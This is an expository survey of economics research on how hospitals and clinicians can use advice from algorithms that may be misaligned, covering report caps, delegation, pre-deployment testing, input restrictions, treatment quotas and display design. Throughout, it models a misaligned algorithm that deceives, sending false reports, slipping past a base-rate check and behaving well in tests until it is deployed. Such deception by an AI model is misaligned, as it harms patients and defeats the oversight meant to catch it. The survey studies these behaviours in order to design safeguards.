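The clinician should discount only the extreme reports. If they accepted every report, a misaligned algorithm would do the most harm by reporting a 0% chance of illness for patients who are probably sick and 100% for those who are probably healthy. The clinician would treat these reports as certain, so no finding of their own could correct them.

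Now suppose the clinician treats any report below 36% as 36% and any report above 64% as 64%. False reports then do less harm because the clinician's own findings can outweigh them, but truthful extreme reports also have less influence. A report between these limits would mislead the clinician less than one at or beyond them, so a misaligned algorithm won't send one. The clinician can therefore safely accept reports between the limits, since they come only from truthful algorithms.

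The edges lie where the cap equals the actual probability that a patient with an extreme report is sick. Among 1,000 patients, with an alignment probability of 0.75, on average about 270 get a truthful report below 36%, and 18% of these are sick. A misaligned algorithm gives another 125 a falsely low report, and 75% of these are sick. Together, about 142 of the 395 patients with a low report are sick, which is 36%.

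The share of correct decisions in this example shows what the cap achieves:

| | Clinician alone | Accepting every report | Capping reports at 36% and 64% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful algorithm | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| Most harmful misaligned algorithm | 75% | 25% | 66% |
| Average if 75% likely to be truthful | 75% | 69% | 77% |

With the cap, even a near-certain report leads the clinician to order tests only if the clinician's own findings give it some support. Suppose the algorithm reports 99%, but the probability based on the clinician's findings alone is 20%. Accepting the report would raise the probability to 96%, but capping it raises the probability only to 31%, so the clinician doesn't order the tests. If the probability from the findings were 40%, the capped report would raise it to 54% and the clinician would order them. Dworczak and Smolin compare this to how hospitals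 often use imaging AI, as a second reader or to decide which scans to read first. They suggest a hospital could also respond to extreme outputs by requiring more tests or a second reading.

If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the whole region moves up. The clinician should then trust high reports more and low reports less.

Here moderate advice stays exact and only extreme reports become indistinguishable, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk a constant bias makes all advice coarse. The clinician also doesn't have to commit to the cap in advance. Dworczak and Smolin prove that, when the possible reports and findings are finite, some such rule is also the best response to the most harmful behaviour, so a clinician who expected that behaviour would have no reason to abandon the rule after seeing a report.

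With more than two states, a report is a list of probabilities and the region can have a complicated shape. When a report falls outside the region, the clinician replaces it with the belief inside the region that would lead to the best decision if the report were true.

An adviser that is probably misaligned can also be useful when there are more possible states. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely diseases, and an aligned adviser names the right one. If the probability a that the adviser is aligned is 0.2, a misaligned adviser can best hide the truth by naming one of the nine wrong diseases at random. The patient then has the named disease with a probability of 20%, twice the base rate, and each other disease with a probability of about 9%. The misaligned adviser could make the advice worthless only if a were 0.1 or less.

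Dworczak and Smolin prove that, with N possible states, the lowest probability of alignment at which an adviser is useful is between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser can learn. This result applies when every change in belief can affect the decision. If a clinician has no private information and only two possible actions, the adviser must be aligned with probability at least 1/2 to be useful, however many diseases are possible.

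### Trusting an algorithm with one kind of decision or with all of them

A clinician who does whatever an algorithm recommends has in effect delegated the decision to it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that matter for delegation: accuracy (how good the algorithm's beliefs are), alignment (how closely its aims match the person's) and reach (which decisions and options are open to it). People already accept imperfect alignment in return for accuracy and reach, for example when they use financial advisers who charge more than they would like to pay.

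Accuracy can make up for doubtful alignment in the treatment example. An adviser that is certainly aligned but can only sort patients into the 70% and 10% groups is worth 0.2 per patient. The perfectly informed adviser is worth at least a − 0.6, where a is the probability that it is aligned, so it is the better choice if a is above 0.8.

To isolate the effect of reach, Herrmann and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with the same beliefs and aims. Each will face a random box containing a gain or loss, and will leave it closed if its average payoff is negative. Alice has access to three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob has access to those three and two more, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5. Alice can expect 0.67 and Bob 1.9, so she should let him act for her even if he charges a fee of 1, which would leave her with 0.9. Reach can also make delegation worse, if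 it exposes the agent to worse problems than the person would have faced.

Trusting an algorithm with every possible decision requires much more. If the algorithm shares the person's aims, the person must totally trust its beliefs. This means that for every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the algorithm expects X to be at least t] ≥ t.

Herrmann and colleagues extend this result from Dorst and colleagues (2021) to algorithms whose aims may differ from those of the person they advise. They prove that the person should delegate every decision to the algorithm only if it shares every preference between options that the person would have after learning its beliefs and aims.

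One of their examples shows why a single kind of decision requires less. A person thinks rain is 50% likely. A forecaster who is far too timid says 60% whenever it will rain and 40% whenever it won't. The person is deciding whether to buy a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains. Whatever the price, letting the forecaster decide is at least as good as deciding without the forecast. But the two can still disagree at some prices. At 90 cents, a person who had heard the 60% forecast would buy, because that forecast means rain is certain, while the forecaster would refuse.

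The proof shows how such a disagreement can cause a loss. Suppose the seller offers the same ticket for 90 cents but cancels the sale unless the forecast is 60%. The person should agree to buy, since they gain 10 cents half the time and never lose. The forecaster would refuse, so the person shouldn't delegate this decision. If every such combination of options is possible, then for any disagreement there is some decision that the person shouldn't delegate.

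When an algorithm's aims differ from the clinician's, a hospital can also have good reason to trust it in one clinic and not in another. The earlier algorithm, with a treatment threshold of 0.4 compared with the clinician's 0.5, was worth following in a group with widely spread probabilities. In a clinic where every patient's probability was between 0.4 and 0.5, it would recommend treating everyone, and following it would lose 0.10 per patient.

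### Where the alignment probability would come from

Dworczak and Smolin take the alignment probability, *a*, as given, but a hospital would have to estimate it. The worst-case payoff of any fixed rule is linear in *a*, so a clinician who thinks *a* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 can use the average, 0.7. A clinician who knows only that *a* is between 0.5 and 0.9, and wants a guarantee, has to use 0.5.

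Tests before deployment could provide evidence of whether a system is aligned. Suppose half of all systems are aligned, and aligned systems always pass the test. If misaligned systems pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a system is aligned from 50% to 91%. If they pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to 53%, which is below the 0.6 threshold in the treatment example.

A misaligned system that recognises a test can behave well until the hospital deploys it. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models tests that simulate the real task and prevent the system from remembering whether it has already been tested. A system that can't distinguish a test from real use risks revealing its misalignment whenever it misbehaves. Such tests can therefore help identify misaligned systems and discourage them from misbehaving.

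A hospital could also learn by trying the algorithm on real cases. In a longer version of their paper, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat this as a repeated choice about whether to delegate, with the results of each choice guiding the next. In their simulations, a standard learning method settled on the better choice when payoffs didn't vary much. But they warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The method also assumes that the algorithm's behaviour stays the same, but a strategic adviser with a reputation to build may change how it behaves.

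Even with a good estimate of the probability that an adviser is aligned, a hospital still risks a large loss, because the same system advises on every patient. If the hospital follows a perfectly informed adviser that is 90% likely to be aligned, the worst-case average for 1,000 patients is a gain of 300, which combines a 90% chance of gaining 400 with a 10% chance of losing 600. A hospital that especially wants to avoid that loss may want a higher probability of alignment, or may stop following the adviser as soon as results look bad.

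### Whether worst-case reasoning is too cautious

The worst case can be far from what a misaligned adviser is likely to do. Suppose the misaligned adviser in the treatment example serves a vendor who earns a fee for every treatment, and therefore recommends treating everyone. Following the advice is then worth 0.4a − 0.2(1 − a), the same as when the misaligned adviser knew nothing about the patients. The clinician gains by following it if the probability of alignment is above one third, compared with 0.6 in the worst case. At a probability of 0.5, a clinician who prepares for the worst ignores the advice and gives up 0.1 per patient.

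Knowing the adviser's aim doesn't always make its advice valuable. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an algorithm that is certainly misaligned and has a known aim. A person tries to guess a string of zeros and ones, while the algorithm's aim is to get the person to guess "one" as often as possible. The algorithm chooses in advance how its signal will depend on the true string.

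Suppose 40 out of 100 patients need treatment. The algorithm does best to recommend treatment for all 40 of them and for 40 of the 60 who don't need it. Exactly half of the recommended treatments are then needed, which is just enough for the clinician to follow the recommendations. The clinician makes the right choice for 60 patients, the same number as by treating nobody.

The algorithm's advice can help the person when the digits in a string are related, but not when they are independent. Yachbes and Tardos prove that even if the algorithm chooses, from the signals that are best for it, the one that helps the person most, the person gets at most 1.5 times as many digits right as without advice. In their six-digit example, the ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26.

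A clinician who has good evidence about an adviser's aim should use that evidence, which the worst-case rule ignores. Without such evidence, how much a clinician loses by being cautious depends on the decision. In the test-ordering example, capping reports lowers the share of correct decisions by 3 percentage points if the algorithm is truthful and raises it by 41 points if the algorithm is as harmful as possible. In the two-action example, a cautious clinician can lose all the benefit of an adviser that would have helped.

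Caution also affects what clinicians should tell the algorithm. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, a clinician never benefits from sharing private information with it. The clinician can already combine that information correctly with the algorithm's report, and a misaligned algorithm could use the information to pick out the patients whom a false report would harm most. Real clinicians often combine evidence badly, so withholding information from an aligned algorithm can make their decisions worse. Fudenberg and Liang study this choice from the designer's side, with limits placed on the algorithm before it gives any advice.

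## Limiting the algorithm's information and discretion

Before using an algorithm that may be misaligned, a hospital can limit the potential harm by restricting the data the algorithm sees and fixing how many patients it may select for treatment. Fudenberg and Liang work out the best combination of these limits for a hospital that doesn't know whether its algorithm is aligned. In the current version of their paper (June 2026), the algorithm chooses which patients to treat. In the first version (September 2025), it reports probabilities and the hospital acts on them, which leaves more room for manipulation.

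### What the hospital knows and controls

The hospital divides its patients into groups, such as age bands, and knows from past data the base rate of needing treatment in each group. It doesn't know what further inputs, such as genetic markers, scans or free-text notes, reveal about who in a group needs treatment. The algorithm knows this exactly. An aligned algorithm selects patients to maximise the hospital's payoff, and a misaligned one selects them to minimise it. A needed treatment is again worth 1 and a needless one −1.

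The hospital has two controls:

- The treatment rate is the share of a group that will get the treatment. The hospital sets the rate, and the algorithm decides which patients fill it.
- The input bounds are the lowest and highest probability of needing treatment that the inputs could reveal for any patient in the group. Bounds of 0 and 1 allow the inputs to identify exactly who needs treatment. If both bounds equal the base rate, the inputs reveal nothing.

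A hospital can count how many patients it treated even if it can't follow an algorithm's reasoning. Fudenberg and Liang point out that US regulators already use approval rates by group to decide which employers and lenders to examine more closely. The hospital could tighten the input bounds by banning some inputs, merging detailed categories into coarser ones, or adding noise, as privacy-protecting systems do.

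The hospital sets both controls without knowing whether the algorithm is aligned or how the inputs relate to need. It judges each design by two payoffs. The best case assumes that the algorithm is aligned and that the inputs are as useful as the bounds allow. The worst case assumes that the algorithm is misaligned and that the inputs are as useful as possible for doing harm. The hospital then maximises

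w × (worst-case payoff) + (1 − w) × (best-case payoff),

where the weight w, between 0 and 1, measures its caution. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this rule in 1951. The September 2025 version suggests reading w as the probability that the algorithm is misaligned, but w also covers pessimism about the inputs.

### Distrust, reliance and the frontier between them

In a group of 900 patients aged 18 to 39 with a base rate of 4/9, 400 need treatment. If the hospital doesn't use the algorithm, its best choice is to treat nobody, which gives a payoff of 0 in both cases. Fudenberg and Liang call this pair of payoffs the distrust point. In a group with a base rate above 1/2, the hospital reaches the distrust point by treating everyone.

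Now suppose the hospital leaves the inputs unrestricted and sets the treatment rate at the base rate, 4/9. An aligned algorithm selects the 400 patients who need treatment, for a payoff of 400. A misaligned one selects 400 of the 500 who don't need it, for a payoff of −400. This pair of payoffs is the reliance point, where an aligned algorithm can do the most good.

The frontier is the set of best-case and worst-case payoffs where the hospital can't improve one without worsening the other. With unrestricted inputs, it is a straight line from the distrust point to the reliance point. Each additional patient the algorithm may select adds 1 to the best-case payoff, where that patient needs treatment, and subtracts 1 from the worst-case payoff, where they don't. At a treatment rate of 1/9, for example, the best-case payoff is 100 and the worst-case payoff is −100.

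The same holds where most patients need treatment. In a group of 900 with a base rate of 7/10, treating everyone yields a payoff of 630 − 270 = 360. Suppose the hospital instead lets the algorithm choose 270 patients to leave untreated. At best, the algorithm is aligned and spares the 270 whom treatment would harm, which raises the payoff by 270 to 630. At worst, it is misaligned and withholds treatment from 270 patients who need it, which lowers the payoff by 270 to 90.

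A treatment rate therefore limits how much the hospital can lose, but doesn't improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. If w is above 1/2, the hospital should not use the algorithm, and if w is below 1/2, it should rely on it fully. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, relying on the algorithm for the younger group is worth 5/8 × (−400) + 3/8 × 400 = −100, or −1/9 per patient, compared with 0 for treating nobody. The rate is still useful, because without one a misaligned algorithm could treat all 500 patients who don't need treatment.

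### What restricting the inputs achieves

Suppose the hospital finds inputs that identify some patients who certainly need treatment, but never put a patient's probability of needing treatment below 1/3. The input bounds are then 1/3 and 1. The probabilities must still average to 4/9, so at most 150 of the 900 patients can have a probability of 1. In that case, the other 750 all have a probability of 1/3, and 250 of them need treatment.

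The hospital sets the treatment rate at 150/900, or 1/6. An aligned algorithm selects the 150 certain cases, for a payoff of 150. A misaligned one selects 150 of the other patients, but has no information that distinguishes those who need treatment. On average 50 of the 150 need it, so the payoff is 50 − 100 = −50. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, the design is worth 5/8 × (−50) + 3/8 × 150 = 25, or 1/36 per patient, which is better than treating nobody.

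Other lower bounds give the following results for the same 900 patients, with the upper bound at 1 and the treatment rate at the largest share of patients who could have a probability of 1:

| Lower bound | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Best-case gain per unit of worst-case loss | Value at w = 5/8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 400 | 400 | −400 | 1 | −100 |
| 0.20 | 275 | 275 | −165 | 1.7 | 0 |
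| 0.33 | 150 | 150 | −50 | 3 | 25 |
| 0.40 | 67 | 67 | −13 | 5 | 17 |
| 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Raising the lower bound improves the trade-off, because a misaligned algorithm can no longer find patients who are almost certain not to need treatment. But it also leaves fewer patients whom an aligned algorithm could identify as certain cases. At w = 5/8, the balance is best at a lower bound of 1/3. For a base rate b below 1/2, Fudenberg and Liang derive the general formula

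lower bound = 1 − √((1 − b) / 2w).

It applies when w is between (1 − b)/2 and 1/(2(1 − b)), or from 0.28 to 0.90 in this group. A hospital whose weight on the worst case is below this range should leave the inputs unrestricted, and one whose weight is above it should exclude the algorithm.

If both bounds are on the same side of the treatment threshold, the inputs can't change the best decision, so the algorithm could use them only to do harm.

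### Why the best bounds are asymmetric

The upper bound stays at 1 because lowering it reduces the payoff in both the best and the worst case. Suppose the hospital chose inputs with bounds of 1/3 and 2/3. The algorithm could then sort the 900 patients into 300 with a probability of 2/3 and 600 with a probability of 1/3. At a treatment rate of 1/3, an aligned algorithm would treat the 300 with the higher probability, for a payoff of 200 − 100 = 100. A misaligned one would treat 300 of the others, for a payoff of −100. Compared with bounds of 1/3 and 1, the best case falls from 150 to 100 and the worst case from −50 to −100. The trade-off is again one for one, as it is whenever the bounds are equally far from 1/2.

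When most patients in a group don't need treatment, the hospital should therefore allow inputs that provide conclusive evidence for treating, but limit how strong the evidence against it can be. In the 2025 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang give the example of cardiac ablation, where some patterns of irregular heartbeat might be strong evidence that a patient needs the procedure, but no pattern would be decisive evidence against it.

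In groups where most patients need treatment, the asymmetry reverses. The hospital would treat everyone by default, so an aligned algorithm helps by finding patients whom treatment would harm. A misaligned one does damage by withholding treatment from patients who need it. The lower bound should stay at 0, and the upper bound should be √(b / 2w), again within a middle range of weights.

At a base rate of 7/10 and w = 5/8, this formula gives an upper bound close to 0.75. The inputs could then show that 60 of 900 patients certainly don't need treatment, while each of the other 840 would have a 0.75 probability of needing it. The hospital lets the algorithm leave 60 patients untreated. If the algorithm is aligned, it chooses the 60 who don't need treatment, and the payoff rises by 60, from 360 to 420. If it is misaligned, it chooses 60 of the others, 45 of whom need treatment, and the payoff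 falls by 30, to 330.

Restricting the inputs therefore doesn't mean making the algorithm less informed about everything. If a hospital blurred all its data equally, it would also weaken the evidence that an aligned algorithm needs to improve on the default.

### Which groups to leave to the algorithm

A hospital that puts weight w on the worst case accepts a worst-case loss only if the best case improves by at least w/(1 − w) for each unit lost. If w is 5/8, this is 5/3, or about 1.7. The best trade-off the hospital can get depends on the group's base rate, because the lower bound can't be above the base rate and the upper bound can't be below it.

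Fudenberg and Liang's example also includes two groups older than the patients aged 18 to 39. In patients over 75, with a base rate of 1/10, the lower bound can be at most 0.1. Even with the tightest useful restrictions, nine in ten of the patients a misaligned algorithm selects may not need treatment, an average loss of 0.8 per patient. An aligned algorithm gains 1 per patient, so the best available trade-off is 1/0.8 = 1.25. In patients aged 18 to 39, the lower bound can rise almost to 4/9, which cuts the average loss to about 0.11 per patient and improves the trade-off to almost 9. In patients aged 40 to 75, with a base rate of 7/10, the best available trade-off is 2.5.

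The hospital should therefore stop relying on the algorithm for patients over 75 when w reaches 5/9, for those aged 40 to 75 at 5/7, and for the youngest at 9/10. In general, the cutoff is

w = 1 / (1 + 2d),

where d is the distance between the base rate and 1/2. As a hospital becomes more cautious, it withdraws the algorithm first from the groups with base rates furthest from 1/2. The order is the same for every weight, and the hospital needs only the base rates to work it out. Some patients therefore lose access to a possibly helpful algorithm before others do, which raises a question of fairness.

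The best design for each group at different weights is:

| Weight on the worst case | Ages 18 to 39 (base rate 4/9) | Ages 40 to 75 (base rate 7/10) | Over 75 (base rate 1/10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Unrestricted inputs, treat 44% | Unrestricted inputs, treat 70% | Unrestricted inputs, treat 10% |
| 0.50 | Bounds 0.25 and 1, treat 25% | Bounds 0 and 0.84, treat 84% | Bounds 0.05 and 1, treat 5% |
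| 0.625 | Bounds 0.33 and 1, treat 17% | Bounds 0 and 0.75, treat 94% | Treat nobody |
| 0.80 | Bounds 0.41 and 1, treat 6% | Treat everyone | Treat nobody |
| 0.95 | Treat nobody | Treat everyone | Treat nobody |

As the weight rises, the hospital relies on the algorithm for fewer groups and restricts it more in the groups that remain. If the hospital fixes the input bounds and varies only the treatment rates, the frontier for all patients together consists of connected straight segments, one for each group in which the algorithm has any discretion. At each corner, the hospital relies on the algorithm fully in some groups and not at all in the rest.

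When the benefit of treatment differs from its harm, the order depends on the actual treatment threshold t. Fudenberg and Liang measure distance as (t − b)/(1 − b) for a group with a base rate b below both t and 1/2, and as (b − t)/b for a group with a base rate above both. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 0.2. The distance is then 0.11 for patients over 75 and 0.71 for those aged 40 to 75, which reverses the order of these two groups. The hospital can gain up to 8 per unit of worst-case loss in the oldest group, but only 0.4 in the middle one. Fudenberg and Liang don't solve the case of a base rate between t and 1/2, which here includes the youngest group.

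### When the algorithm reports probabilities

In Fudenberg and Liang's September 2025 version, the hospital gives the algorithm an attribute that splits a group of patients, such as diet or recent travel, and asks how likely the patients in each part are to need treatment. It treats everyone whose reported probability is at least 1/2, instead of fixing a treatment rate. As a safeguard, it checks that the reported probabilities average to the known base rate.

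A false report can pass this check. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients need treatment, and the attribute perfectly separates them from the other 600. An aligned algorithm reports this, and the hospital gains 400. A misaligned one reports a probability of 0 for the 400 and 2/3 for the 600. These probabilities also average to 0.4 across all patients, so the hospital doesn't detect the false report. It treats the 600 patients, none of whom need treatment, and loses 600.

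The hospital can protect itself by choosing an attribute that separates only a small share of the patients from the rest. If the attribute separates 100 patients, the algorithm can't get the hospital to treat the other 900, because it would have to report that at least 450 of them need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 400 patients do. The algorithm can affect only the decision about the 100, so the hospital gains or loses at most 100.

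This protection fails once the attribute separates 200 patients, because the algorithm can then report a probability of exactly 1/2 for the other 800. The hospital therefore keeps the share just under 20%, where it stands to gain or lose almost 200. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point. For the same 1,000 patients, the possible designs compare as follows:

| Design | Best case | Worst case |
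| --- | --- | --- |
| No attribute | 0 | 0 |
| Attribute separates just under 20% (hedge point) | 200 | −200 |
| Attribute separates 25% | 250 | −450 |
| Attribute separates 40% | 400 | −600 |
| Unrestricted inputs and a fixed treatment rate of 40% (2026 version) | 400 | −400 |

If the hospital moves from the hedge point to the attribute that separates 40%, it gains another 200 in the best case but loses another 400 in the worst. So it should give the algorithm the 40% attribute only if w is below 1/3. If w is between 1/3 and 1/2, it should hedge, and if w is above 1/2, it should give the algorithm no attribute.

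Hedging is necessary only at base rates between 1/3 and 2/3. At a base rate of 1/4, if an attribute separates out 25% of the patients, the algorithm can't report that half of the remaining 75% need treatment without contradicting the known base rate. Close to 1/2, the algorithm can misreport in either direction and the safe share shrinks, from 30% at a base rate of 0.65 to 4% at 0.52. A hospital with groups at both of these base rates should start to hedge in the first group when w reaches about 0.13 and in the second when w reaches 0.48. It should exclude the algorithm from both when w passes 1/2.

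A fixed treatment rate makes hedging unnecessary. With a rate of 40%, a misaligned algorithm can still choose the wrong 400 patients, but no false report can raise the number to 600. In their June 2026 version, Fudenberg and Liang show that a hospital that fixes the rate can match or improve on any pair of best and worst cases from the reporting design. The hospital can set the rate to treat as many patients as an aligned algorithm's report would lead it to treat, which leaves a misaligned algorithm less room to do harm. Their April 2026 draft had already adopted fixed rates.

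### How much depends on the assumptions

The treatment rate in the model is an exact quota, so the algorithm must fill it even if the inputs are useless. With a rate of 4/9 in the youngest group, an aligned algorithm with useless inputs would have to treat 400 patients at random, for an average loss of 44. Neither the best nor the worst case includes this loss, because both assume that the inputs are informative. In groups where the default is to treat nobody, replacing the quota with a ceiling would avoid the loss, because an aligned algorithm could then treat fewer patients. The best and worst cases would stay at 400 and −400.

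An appendix to the September 2025 version separates doubts about the inputs from doubts about the algorithm. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients need treatment and the hospital uses the reporting design. If the algorithm is aligned but the inputs are useless, it reports this and the hospital treats nobody, for a payoff of 0. If the algorithm is misaligned but the inputs identify exactly the 300 patients who need treatment, it also does best to report that the inputs are useless, because at this base rate the only patients it could get the hospital to treat are those 300, who would benefit. The payoff is 300 if the algorithm is aligned and the inputs identify those patients exactly, −300 if the algorithm is misaligned and the inputs are useless, and 0 otherwise.

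A hospital that puts a weight of only 1/4 on harmful or useless inputs expects to gain 0.75 × 300 = 225 from an aligned algorithm and to lose 0.25 × 300 = 75 to a misaligned one. The trade-off improves to three to one without any limit on what the inputs can reveal. With a fixed rate of 30%, a misaligned algorithm with the same informative inputs could instead treat 300 patients who don't need it. The proof that fixed rates are at least as good compares only the extreme cases, so it doesn't show that they are better for a hospital with this more moderate view.

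Fudenberg and Liang also assume that the algorithm has learned exactly how the inputs relate to need, because they are concerned with highly capable systems. A misaligned algorithm that had learned nothing from the inputs could only choose patients at random, and the hospital's loss in the youngest group would be 44 instead of 400. For less capable systems, the calculated worst case is therefore too pessimistic and the best case too optimistic.

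Few real algorithms would be fully aligned with the hospital's aims or completely opposed to them. If a vendor earns the same fee for every treatment, fixing the treatment rate removes any reason to recommend too many, because the algorithm no longer affects the number of treatments. But a vendor who earned more from some patients would still have a reason to select the wrong ones. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for future work, and suggest modelling it as a mixture of the hospital's aim and another one to see whether the straight frontier would then curve. Herrmann and colleagues find that moderate misalignment can be acceptable for particular kinds of decisions, so limits that guard against complete opposition may often be stricter than necessary.

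The hospital in the model makes its choice once. A real hospital could start with a low treatment rate, follow up the patients the algorithm selected, and raise the rate if most of them had needed treatment. Fudenberg and Liang note that relying on the algorithm early would provide evidence about its alignment but risk early harm. A misaligned algorithm might also behave well until the rate rose, just as it might during tests before deployment.

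The hardest assumption to meet is that the hospital can choose inputs with known bounds, because it must know the limits of what an input could reveal without knowing what the input actually reveals. Fudenberg and Liang treat the bounds as abstract quantities and suggest that later work could derive them from properties of the data, such as how many values an input can take. They prove that the frontier would not change if the hospital could also choose how common each value is.

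Bounds that hold for each input separately may fail for several inputs together. Suppose each of two findings can lower the probability of needing treatment in the youngest group from 4/9 to 1/3. If the findings are independent among patients who need treatment, and also among those who don't, a patient with both findings has only a 24% probability of needing treatment. A hospital that approved the inputs one at a time would set its lower bound too high.

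The treatment rate limits the damage from such a mistake. Suppose the hospital believes that the bounds are 1/3 and 1 and sets a rate of 1/6, but the inputs reveal exactly who needs treatment. A misaligned algorithm could select 150 patients who don't need it, for a loss of 150 instead of the 50 the hospital expected. At w = 5/8, the design would be worth about −38 instead of 25, so the hospital would have done better to treat nobody. With a rate of 4/9, the same mistake could have led to a loss of 400.

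Finally, the hospital in the 2026 version carries out the algorithm's selection without clinician review. A clinician with private information could catch some wrong selections, but might also overrule correct ones. If clinicians make the final decision, the hospital controls the treatment rate only indirectly, through the information they get from the algorithm.

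## Choosing what the algorithm tells the decision-maker

A hospital that leaves treatment decisions to clinicians still chooses what the algorithm shows them, such as an exact probability, a recommendation, a risk category or a few findings from the patient's record. This choice can change who gets treated even if every message is true and every clinician is rational.

### Persuading a rational clinician

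Suppose a hospital earns money from every treatment and wants as many as possible. The base rate is 0.3 and the stakes are equal, so clinicians without advice treat nobody. The hospital knows exactly who needs treatment and can choose any rule for its recommendations, but clinicians will know the rule. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow solved this kind of problem in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), where a prosecutor who wants convictions has the hospital's role and a judge has the clinician's.

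The hospital does best to recommend treatment for everyone who needs it and for 3/7 of those who don't. Per 1,000 patients:

| | Need treatment | Do not need it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital recommends treatment | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Hospital recommends no treatment | 0 | 400 | 400 |

After a recommendation to treat, clinicians put the probability that the patient needs treatment at exactly 1/2, as they did with the misaligned algorithm whose aim was known. This makes them indifferent between treating and not treating, and the model assumes that indifferent clinicians follow advice. They therefore treat 60% of patients, although they know that only 30% need it. Patients' total payoff is 300 − 300 = 0, the same as with no advice, whereas honest recommendations would have yielded 300.

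The hospital can't go further. If it recommended treatment for half of the patients who don't need it, the posterior would be 300/650, or 46%, and clinicians would treat nobody. This limit is called the obedience constraint, and it requires that the clinician be willing to follow each recommendation after hearing it. It matches the earlier condition for following an honest algorithm's advice, except that it allows ties. For a recommendation to treat, the total benefit of the needed treatments must be at least as large as the total harm of the needless ones, or bsB ≥ (1 − b)fH in the earlier symbols. If the treatment threshold t is above the base rate b, the largest share of patients the hospital can get treated is b/t. At a threshold of 0.4, that would be 75%.

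The rule works only if the hospital commits to it, for instance by using software that outsiders can audit. Otherwise clinicians would ignore its recommendations, as they ignored the vendor's in the cheap-talk example. Even with commitment, a clinician with any private finding against treatment would override a recommendation to treat, because the recommendation leaves the probability at only 1/2.

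The solution can be found by drawing the hospital's payoff as a curve over the posterior. Treatment follows whenever the posterior is at least 1/2, so the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. The hospital can produce any set of posteriors that averages 0.3. To maximize its average payoff, it puts 60% of patients at 1/2, the lowest posterior that leads to treatment, and the other 40% at 0. A designer who wants good decisions can use the same method with a different payoff curve.

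### When to show a score, blur it or bypass the clinician

A hospital that shares a clinician's aims has no reason to withhold free information if the clinician would use it perfectly. But people underweight advice, double count evidence and stop looking when a score seems decisive. There are infinitely many ways to display the information, so a hospital can't test each one in a trial.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measure a single curve, V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated score of x. They call it a sufficient statistic because, under their main assumption, it is all the designer needs to know about how people respond.

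Suppose half of all patients have a score of 0.5 and half have 0.9. Clinicians who see the exact score judge 62% of the first group and 84% of the second correctly, for an average of 73%. The hospital could instead pool the two groups and tell clinicians only that the probability is 0.7. If clinicians who are told 0.7 are right 70% of the time, showing the exact scores is better. If they are right 76% of the time, perhaps because an uncertain score makes them examine cases more carefully, pooling is better.

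Showing every score is generally better than pooling scores when V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve never runs below the curve. Where the curve bulges upwards, pooling the scores on either side of the bulge can help.

The hospital can also automate a decision, letting the algorithm make it alone. An algorithm with a calibrated score of x is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At a score of 0.9, the algorithm is right 90% of the time and the clinicians 84%. Automating those cases and showing the score for the rest would raise the average to 76%. For a rational clinician, V is never below the algorithm's own accuracy, so automation can't improve decisions.

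Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia as true or false, and could search the web. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access. Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but on different statements. When the AI's probability was 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI.

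The estimated curve was close to convex. The best design was therefore to automate the cases with confident scores and show people the exact score for the others. In September 2024, the researchers compared this design with four alternatives, using new participants:

| Design | Accuracy predicted from the first stage | Accuracy observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automate confident cases, show the score for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
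| Automate confident cases, hide the score for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| No automation, show every score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| No automation, show one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No automation, show only the base rate | 67.3% | 68.9% |

When people had to make every decision, seeing the AI's score raised accuracy by more than three percentage points, and showing the score as one of three coarse levels worked as well as showing the exact number. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people, showing them its score added almost nothing to accuracy, because an uncertain score gives them little information.

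Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to predict results for the more accurate GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone classifies 86.4% of statements correctly. The best design would still leave 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy to only 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's score, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions involved no new participants and assume that people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's.

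### Does the curve stay the same when the display changes?

The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. This means that people told "70%" do equally well whether the algorithm's score is exactly 0.7 or is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. If this is false, a curve measured with exact scores can't predict what happens when the hospital pools scores.

The September experiment tested this directly. In the design with three levels, the curve predicted accuracies of 73% at the lowest level and 79% at the highest, and participants achieved 73% and 78%. A common alternative, which uses people's accuracy on the same cases without AI help, would have predicted 61% and 74%.

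When participants saw only the base rate, they were right 68.9% of the time, slightly more than the predicted 67.3%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably arose because statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people. A statement with an AI score of 65% is usually hard, while a person told only that "65% of statements are true" judges a mixture of easy and hard statements.

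This problem grows as the person's evidence overlaps more with the algorithm's. In the extreme case, both have exactly the same information. Consider two displays that each convey a probability of 0.5. If the algorithm's score is 0.5, the person knows nothing more and is right half the time. If the score is either 0 or 1 and the display hides which, the person already knows the answer and is always right.

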